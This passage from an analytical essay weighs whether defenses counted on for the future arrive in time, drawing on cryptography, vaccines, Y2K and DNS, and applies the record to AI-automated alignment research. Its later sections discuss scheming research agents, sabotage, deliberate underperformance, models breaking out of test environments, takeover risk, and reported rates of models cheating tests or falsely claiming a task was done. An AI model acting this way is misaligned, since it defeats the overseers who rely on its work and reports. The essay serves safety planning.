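| Mixed cases split | 20 | 18% | 45% |
| Related cases merged | 9 | 9% | 64% |

The split count separates Triple DES users from single DES users, divides RSA into website signatures, recorded secrets and old devices, and adds SHA-1's users outside the web. It also adds HIV treatment, which was late but has no row of its own in the main table because the 1984 forecast was about a vaccine. The merged count combines DES with RSA and MD5 with SHA-1. It also treats the three malware cases as one case, scored as late, and the three attempts to identify fakes as one case, scored as never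 arrived.

The sample is small and not random. The 15 settled cases are well documented and still written about, and several involve the same companies. Even if they were independent random draws, the 95% range for the success rate would be about 2 to 30% on the strict count and 30 to 75% on the generous one. The numbers support little more than the conclusion that complete success was unusual and partial success was common.

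### Which patterns hold up

Among the 14 settled bets that were not fully in time, deployment was the main cause of delay in seven and invention or development in six. COVID-19 vaccines were delayed by both. All seven deployment cases involve software or the internet, so deployment's reputation for being the slow part is deserved in computer security but much less so in medicine or forensics.

Defenses spread faster where a few providers could install them for everyone. Browser makers retired SHA-1, large webmail services filtered spam for their users, and hosting companies helped spread quantum-resistant key exchange. Provenance records are an exception, because a handful of phone makers and social platforms could deploy them widely but mostly haven't. Providers therefore seem to need a motive as well as the ability. Murphy and Stone note that although some of the security spending of companies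 like Apple and Google benefits their users, organizations often run enough homegrown software to need investment of their own.

When attackers adapt, defenses tend to need permanent maintenance. Virus scanners, spam filters and deepfake detectors all need constant updates. Olympic retesting is a partial exception, since athletes can't alter a stored sample. Windows firewalls are another, because they kept working for years against the kind of worm they were built for, although criminals moved to other attacks. Some defenses need upkeep for reasons unrelated to an adversary. For example, stockpiled vaccines expire and have to be replaced.

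The evidence that stopgaps decide outcomes is weaker. Triple DES clearly did, because without it the replacement for DES would have come too late. Lockdowns and masks kept many people alive until they could get a COVID-19 vaccine. The old anthrax vaccine was a sensible purchase, but no large attack has tested it. Blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within the hour prevented almost no infections.

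The defense that worked was often not the one people had promised. Gates had put his hopes in making senders pay for email, but filters cleaned up inboxes. Drugs, rather than a vaccine, now control HIV. Firewalls did more against worms than faster cures could have, and the newer licensed anthrax vaccine is an improved version of the old one. SHA-1, however, was replaced as planned. A planner who backs several approaches therefore has better odds than one who backs a single mechanism. But if any useful invention counts, it also becomes easier to claim success afterward.

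These patterns came from the same cases that seem to confirm them, so the fit between them is weak evidence. The migration to post-quantum cryptography is a slightly fairer check because it isn't among the 15 cases. So far, it has gone quickly in browsers and slowly in hardware, as the experience with SHA-1 and DES would suggest.

### Successes that people forget

When a defense works in time, people have little to remember. The best-known example is the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. They mostly assumed that somebody would replace their programs long before then. They were counting on a future defense, with the unusual advantage that everyone knew to the second when the main threat would arrive.

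*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on repairs. Hundreds of faults appeared after the date change, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The committee judged the spending necessary.

Many people concluded instead that the danger had been a myth. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, disagrees and describes failures that engineers found beforehand. When Chrysler set the clocks at one factory forward to 31 December 1999, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three, but even one faulty controller could stop a production line. Thomas led international Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, so he had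 some stake in the work having been worthwhile. But he acknowledges that suppliers pushed customers into unnecessary upgrades, sometimes by refusing to certify equipment that contained no clock.

The skeptics' best evidence comes from places that prepared less. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls correctly predicting few critical problems anywhere, and notes that many small businesses and schools waited to fix whatever broke. The Senate committee was somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that countries that started late had learned from those that started earlier, done more work in the last two months than outsiders realized, and in many cases temporarily turned their clocks back. Forecasters had also badly overestimated how many chips built into equipment would fail. In early 1999 they expected 2 to 3%, but tests late that year pointed to 0.001%.

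Both sides are probably right, but about different systems. Large banks and government agencies had old records full of two-digit years, and leaving those alone would have been reckless. Much of the money spent on small equipment may have achieved little. Nobody can say how much difference the repairs made, because no large bank left its systems unfixed for comparison.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make DNS servers store false addresses, which could send a bank's customers to an imitation of its site. He told the main software makers in secret, and they released patches together on 8 July. Before the patch, a forger often had to guess only a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. The patch also made servers vary the port they used for each query, raising the number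 of combinations to as many as four billion. Details of the flaw leaked about two weeks later, and attack code soon followed, while many servers were still unpatched. The patch was a stopgap, and the intended permanent fix, digital signatures on DNS answers, spread much more slowly.

If Y2K counts as in time and DNS as partly in time, the strict estimate rises from 12% to 16% and the generous one from 53% to 58%. Bringing the strict estimate to 50% would take 13 forgotten full successes and no forgotten failures. There may well be that many forgotten successes, but failures are missing from the record too. The Senate committee noted that companies had no incentive to report Y2K faults, and that 32 countries officially reported none even though reliable news services had found some. Flame's forged certificate went unnoticed for two years, and intelligence agencies don't announce which ciphers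 they can read.

### Why the forecasts were optimistic

Four of the forecasts in the table were for results within about two years. The first human trial of an HIV vaccine began after three years, and no vaccine has followed. IBM's immune system took six years to become a commercial product. VaxGen never delivered its anthrax vaccine, and Gates's three ways of charging for spam never came into general use.

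Psychologists call this kind of error the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects usually run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55, leaving out four who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped counting. Only 30% finished by the date of their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

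The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did. But they were too optimistic because students thought about their plans and dismissed earlier delays as bad luck. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked people to connect their past experience to the new prediction, and the optimism disappeared.

Reference-class forecasting applies the same idea to large projects. A forecaster collects similar past projects, looks at how they turned out, and places the new project in that distribution. Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average cost overrun then fell from 38% to 5%.

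Part of this impressive change may be less useful than it looks. An overrun is the gap between the forecast and the final cost, so a higher forecast shrinks the gap without making a railway any cheaper. A bigger budget may even encourage more spending. The 38% also came from an earlier Treasury study, because officials no longer had the records of the older projects. However, Park found that British projects beat their target for staying within budget, while comparable American projects, which didn't use the method, fell short of it.

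*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favorable but mixed results. The hard part is choosing the class, because a broad class contains many projects that differ a lot, while a narrow one may contain too few to be reliable. One of the reviewed studies, which covered 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also rejected some good ones. Some researchers blame overruns more on complexity and ordinary error than on optimism.

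This research supports starting from the record before considering why the next case might be different. It gives much less support to treating 12% or 53% as a calibrated probability, because a table containing both ciphers and vaccines is a far more varied class than roads or dams. The record can also be too pessimistic, as it was for the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed faster than any before them.

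### Whether the balance between attack and defense changes

Individual bets on future defenses may go badly even if defense keeps pace with offense over the long run. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. He points out that the share of the population killed in war has shown almost no long-run trend since 1400, despite enormous changes in weapons. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend themselves, so they look for protection against their own inventions.

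*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply from 2024, welcomes the use of historical data but objects that war deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. If one state destroys another, a later recovery of the balance hardly matters to the victims. And the worst wars have become deadlier, even though the average shows no trend.

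The objection about temporary advantages is the most important one for bets on future defenses, because those bets concern periods when defense temporarily lags. HIV treatment eventually restored some balance, but tens of millions of people had died by then. Losses can also stay stable while the balance between attack and defense changes, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. If encryption had failed in the 1990s, there would be less online banking and so less to steal.

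It may not make sense to speak of a single offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to the damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how vulnerable the targets are, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how to steer the balance toward safety, and cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

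Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked a narrower question, which is what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random and a defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

If each side finds two of ten flaws, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, when the two sides mostly find different flaws, and helps the defender later, when the defender has found nearly all of them.

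The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where larger armies first help an attacker break through gaps and then let the defender fill them. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, some points have gaps that an attacker can use.
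- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and gets somewhere if it succeeds at even one point.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That is 2.5 missiles in an attack of 10 and 25 in an attack of 100. If both sides spend more, only the attacker benefits, because the ship's interceptors get in each other's way when it fires too many.

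Spam doesn't meet it either, because spammers can always write another message. Software is more promising, but the simple model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the two sides search independently. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, that helps the defender.

The model also leaves out deployment. In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice an attacker can still use it on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. If defenders find all ten flaws but a hospital has installed only seven of the fixes, an attacker can still use the other three against the hospital.

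## Whether the record applies to alignment

A hospital can take months to install a patch that already exists, but an AI company can replace a model on its own servers in a day. Differences like this one determine how far the historical record is a guide to alignment. The argument from the record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Plans that count on a future defense often run late.
2. Plans to have AI systems do most alignment research count on a future defense.
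3. Alignment does not differ from the earlier cases in any way that changes the odds.
4. Alignment plans will therefore probably run late too.

The record supports the first premise if "late" includes defenses that were ready in time for only some people, since the defense was fully in time in only one of the 15 settled bets. That standard is right if a single misaligned system could do irreversible harm, but too strict if the early failures turn out to be small.

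The second premise is nearly true by definition. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the title phrase for strategies that make central use of future AI labor and don't assume that people first make radical progress on their own. But some people think that much of the defense already exists. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that Dario Amodei was arguing along these lines around 2018. By Irving's account, Amodei's view is that a model trained on good behavior will keep behaving well as developers scale it up.

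Irving trusts this much less, partly because of a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely, but it would write racist poems. One old model is weak evidence about current ones, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he doesn't want anyone to depend on that.

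Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Alignment differs from the earlier cases in ways that both help and hurt.

### Advantages that earlier defenders lacked

A natural virus can spread before a vaccine exists, but a dangerous AI system exists only after somebody trains it, so developers partly choose the attack date. The scientists who warned about mirror life relied on the same fact when they recommended never building it. Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow AI development if they agreed to. That is far fewer people than the hundreds of thousands whose computers Code Red infected.

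The hard part is getting companies to agree to wait. If one waits and another doesn't, the attack date depends on the one that doesn't. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected to a ban because stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up, leaving more competitors in the race if it resumed.

Alignment researchers may also get help from the technology they are trying to make safe. MacAskill made this point in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing for a halt to the race to superintelligence. In passages quoted in Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he thinks people only need to align a system near human level, then work with it to align a slightly stronger one, and so on, so it is a mistake to ask whether they can align a superintelligence by themselves.

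Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives an argument for going this way. He borrows Leike's idea of a first rough product, an "alignment MVP", which he defines as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts:

1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, and then finish the job with its help.
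3. The route through an alignment MVP is therefore open whenever the unaided route is, and it may be open when the unaided route isn't.

The argument is sound, but it concerns only what is possible given enough time. Carlsmith sees lack of time as a serious way the plan could fail, and he thinks holding back capabilities remains very important even after alignment research is automated.

The timing problem is also why MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that people can't leave everything to later AI. They say waiting makes sense for a task like searching for new drugs by hand, because later AI will soon outdo whatever people achieve now. Waiting fails when the danger comes before the AI that could deal with it, or when the chance to act passes early. They list an AI takeover among the dangers that may come too soon.

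Finally, an AI company can deploy a fix at once, as a browser maker can. This matters a lot, because slow deployment was the main cause of delay in half of the bets that fell short. But a company can do this only for the models it runs itself. It can't update copies that other people have downloaded or make a competitor adopt its methods.

### Fewer chances to learn from failure

HIV researchers have run one failed vaccine trial after another and learned from each. Cryptographers broke SIKE before many people depended on it. Irving points out that AI developers can also fail and try again when they work on capabilities, because a training run that produces a weak model does no harm. But they might not get a second attempt after a serious enough alignment failure.

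MacAskill answers that if each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, developers can learn from mistakes while they are still small. Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day hasn't made a coup impossible. The general may behave perfectly for years while a coup would fail, but that is poor evidence of what he will do once it would succeed.

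The analogy shows why danger may not increase smoothly even if capability does, but it doesn't show that earlier tests are worthless. A ruler who had caught the general plotting with 50 soldiers would have learned something important, and companies have already caught AI systems breaking out of test environments. The value of early tests depends on whether developers find the causes of such failures or just suppress the symptoms. Bensinger thinks they mostly suppress the symptoms.

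MacAskill and Bensinger are closer on policy than their exchange first suggested. Bensinger took the review to mean that companies should race ahead. MacAskill replied that he wants the option of slowing down and supports efforts to slow the period of fastest progress. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10% and favors many partial measures over a single global ban.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

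Even a company with plenty of time and well-meaning AI researchers could go wrong, according to Bowkis and colleagues at AISI. They set aside the possibility that the research agents are scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument goes like this:

1. Before deploying a new agent, a developer needs a realistic estimate of the chance that it is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment.
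2. Nobody can measure that chance directly, since it would mean putting the agent where it could do serious harm and watching what happened. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.
3. That judgment is a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria for success. People get some fuzzy tasks systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether".
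4. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. On tasks that people judge badly, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
5. The developer must combine many results into one assessment. If the results share a hidden weakness, the assessment can be far too confident even when no single result is wrong.
6. Later experiments corrected the physicists. A developer who deploys a dangerous agent because of a mistaken assessment may find out too late.

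Human research has errors too, so the argument depends on AI errors being harder to catch. Besides the effect of training for approval, Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

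There is already some evidence that AI models act dishonestly when they can't complete a task. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The testers could easily recognize these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed, which nobody would know in advance about a real alignment problem.

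A numerical example shows the danger in combining results. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten studies then give favorable results, each twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds in favor of safety rise to 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

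Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models work, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the studies would come out well whether or not the agent was scheming. The odds of scheming against safety are then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

which makes the risk about 9%, roughly 90 times higher. Another 90 studies based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

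Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for these tasks and find problems with both. A developer could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents will learn the wrong thing. The developer could also use scalable oversight methods, such as debate, to split a hard judgment into easier pieces. Some of the pieces would still need judgment, though, and current methods have no good way to combine correlated probabilities.

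Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can settle disputes. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. For instance, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them.

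This is a good plan for getting started, and AISI's argument doesn't rule it out. But Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment. He expects that people could do this for the first automated researchers. AISI's argument is stronger for later generations, when agents combine the evidence and people understand less of the work.

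Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would lead to disaster, so their argument supports caution but not a particular probability of disaster. The history of hair comparison suggests that their worry is realistic, since examiners overstated the same kind of evidence for decades.

### When the system works against the check

If the agents are scheming, checking their work gets harder. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing the work of an employee who wants the company to fail. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones, and scientists have rarely had to design their methods to catch sabotage. A scheming system might also do poor research on purpose, so that people never learn what it could have contributed.

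Virus writers and spammers adapted to defenses too, but they didn't write the antivirus software or spam filters. An AI system doing alignment research would help build the defense against its own successors, and perhaps against itself.

Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't be either. If they are, developers might still detect it. As a last resort, they could use scheming systems only for work that people can check very thoroughly, though he finds this frightening. The weaker monitoring that AISI reported in December makes detection somewhat harder to count on than when he wrote.

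### Whether companies will spend the labor on safety

In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, Michael Dickens doubts that companies will carry out this plan. He points out that they already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and he sees little reason to expect them to assign human-level AI differently. A company with a rival a few months behind would face the same pressure it faces now.

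One reply is that alignment's share of research labor doesn't have to change. Suppose a company gives alignment 5%. If AI multiplies the company's total research labor by 100, alignment gets 100 times as much as before. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder, which nobody knows. A larger share would presumably still improve the odds.

Another reply is that capabilities research needs more computing power than alignment research, so cheap AI labor should speed up alignment research more. Carlsmith agrees that alignment experiments often need much less computing power. But a commenter on Dickens's post cites an interpretability paper in which Anthropic researchers thought that identifying all the concepts one of their models represents internally would take much more computing power than training the model had. Work of that kind would compete with capabilities research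 for the same machines.

OpenAI's safety work did grow quickly in 2026, but partly in response to a security incident. Governments have funded vaccines in the same way, spending the most just after an outbreak. Dickens argues that a company that intends to put safety first at the critical time should show that by putting safety first now. Companies can fairly answer that today's models are less dangerous than tomorrow's, but outsiders can't test that answer until it is too late to do much.

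In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Dickens also objects that the companies are relying on a technique "never before used in history" for a problem of unknown difficulty. He is right that the earlier cases contain no close precedent. That makes the historical success rate a less reliable guide to alignment, but it is no reason to expect better odds.

Alignment differs from security, but the differences don't clearly make the plans sound. Alignment's main advantages depend on companies choosing to wait, to devote labor to safety and to share what works, and the results will be hard to check whatever they choose.

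### What happens if AI speeds everything up

The two-date formula from the start gives the chance that a defense is in place before the attack:

P(defense first) = e^(−aL) × d/(d + a).

With yearly rates of d = 0.2 for invention and a = 0.1 for the attack, and a deployment lag L of five years, the chance is 40%. If AI makes research ten times faster, d rises to 2 and a to 1, and the ratio d/(d + a) is still two-thirds. But deployment still takes five years, while the attack now arrives in one year on average, so the chance falls to e^(−5) × 2/3, or about 0.4%.

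| What becomes ten times faster | Average wait for the attack | Deployment lag | Chance that the defense is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 5 years | 40% |
| Invention only | 10 years | 5 years | 58% |
| Invention and attack | 1 year | 5 years | 0.4% |
| Invention, attack and nine-tenths of the deployment work | 1 year | 11 months | 26% |
| Invention, attack and all of the deployment work | 1 year | 6 months | 40% |

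If everything speeds up equally, the odds don't change, but they can drop a lot if even a small part stays slow. In the fourth row, the chance drops from 40% to 26% even though only six months of the original five years of deployment work fail to speed up.

The tenfold figure is only an illustration. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. If the five-year lag stayed the same, that would reduce the chance to 15% with progress three times as fast, or 5% with progress five times as fast.

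So it matters which parts of alignment are like a fixed lag. Writing code, running small experiments and checking formal proofs should all speed up a great deal. Several other steps probably won't:

- **Watching a model in use.** If a problem appears only after months of ordinary use, nobody can find it in a week.
- **Large training runs.** Testing whether a different way of training prevents scheming may require training big models from the beginning, which takes time on scarce machines.
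- **Human review.** People read and think at the same speed as before, however much research the agents produce.
- **Agreement between companies and governments.** MacAskill and Moorhouse note that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not shorten this much.

They compare the effect to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he says it may take 10 to 20. On the shorter timetable, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would already have to be about half finished.

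Under the formula, a pause helps more when the lag is short. Suppose research runs at ten times its old speed and all developers stop for 90 days as soon as somebody invents a working defense. With a five-year lag, the pause raises the chance that the defense is in place before the attack from 0.4% to only 0.6%. With a six-month lag, the chance rises from 40% to 52%. Short waits like the ones Amodei proposes therefore help a company much more if it has already made its deployment fast. If every developer waited until the defense was fully in place, the lag would stop mattering and the chance would be 67% at any speed. In the remaining third of cases, the attack comes before anyone has invented the defense.

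### What a plan would need

A plan should have a date or a measurable trigger, and a result that would count as failure. Gates gave a date for solving spam but no measure, so after the date passed, people were still arguing about whether he had been right. Bensinger makes the same complaint about automated alignment research. Its supporters can always say "Maybe next year!", so he asks what test result would convince them that it isn't working, and how much time governments would then have to respond.

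MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. That point may not be far off, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, though the two measures differ. Companies could pair the trigger with a test from AISI's proposals, in which one team hides errors in a body of alignment research and another tries to find them with AI help. A company might commit not to train a stronger model unless the second team had found, say, 90% of the errors by the time AI did half the research.

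The plan also needs a tested stopgap. Triple DES stayed strong while cryptographers prepared AES, but AI monitoring may not hold up as well. Developers would have to retest the monitoring on each new model, including models deliberately trained to evade it.

MacAskill proposes another stopgap, making deals with AI systems that might be misaligned. He explained the idea to Rob Wiblin in February 2026. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. A risk-averse system would accept far less, as most people would, so developers could try to train systems to be risk-averse and then pay them to reveal misalignment. But the system would have to believe the offer, which it might not be able to tell apart from another test. Bensinger adds that such deals would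 stop working once a system was confident that it could take over. The approach could be useful for a limited period, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

Developers should keep detailed logs of what their AI systems do when they carry out research, and review the logs again when better methods appear. Olympic retesting worked because athletes couldn't change their stored samples, and AI systems must likewise be unable to alter their logs. Someone also has to schedule the reviews, or the logs may sit unexamined for years, as the skirt in the Dunne case did. The natural time for a review is just before each handover to a stronger system, because a review after the last handover might find a problem when nobody could fix it.

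Safety methods should be easy to replace, and they shouldn't all depend on the same assumption. That is how hybrid encryption survived the failure of SIKE. Using different assumptions also helps when evidence is correlated. In the example of the ten studies, 90 more of the same kind left the risk at 9%. One good result from a study that didn't rely on the shared theory would cut it to 1%, if that result was ten times as likely with a safe agent as with an unsafe one.

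The hardest requirement is to decide in advance what happens if the defense is late. The web's move away from SHA-1, the only bet that was fully in time, was backed by such a decision. It helped that the browser makers who set the deadline didn't bear most of the cost. An AI company that sets its own deadline does bear the cost, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training when keeping it became expensive.

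That is a reason for somebody else, most likely a government, to enforce the deadline. Irving describes a possible temporary pause in which companies would stop training the dangerous model for at least a few months and move people and computers to safety work. They could also switch to safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which no company would choose while its rivals were still racing.
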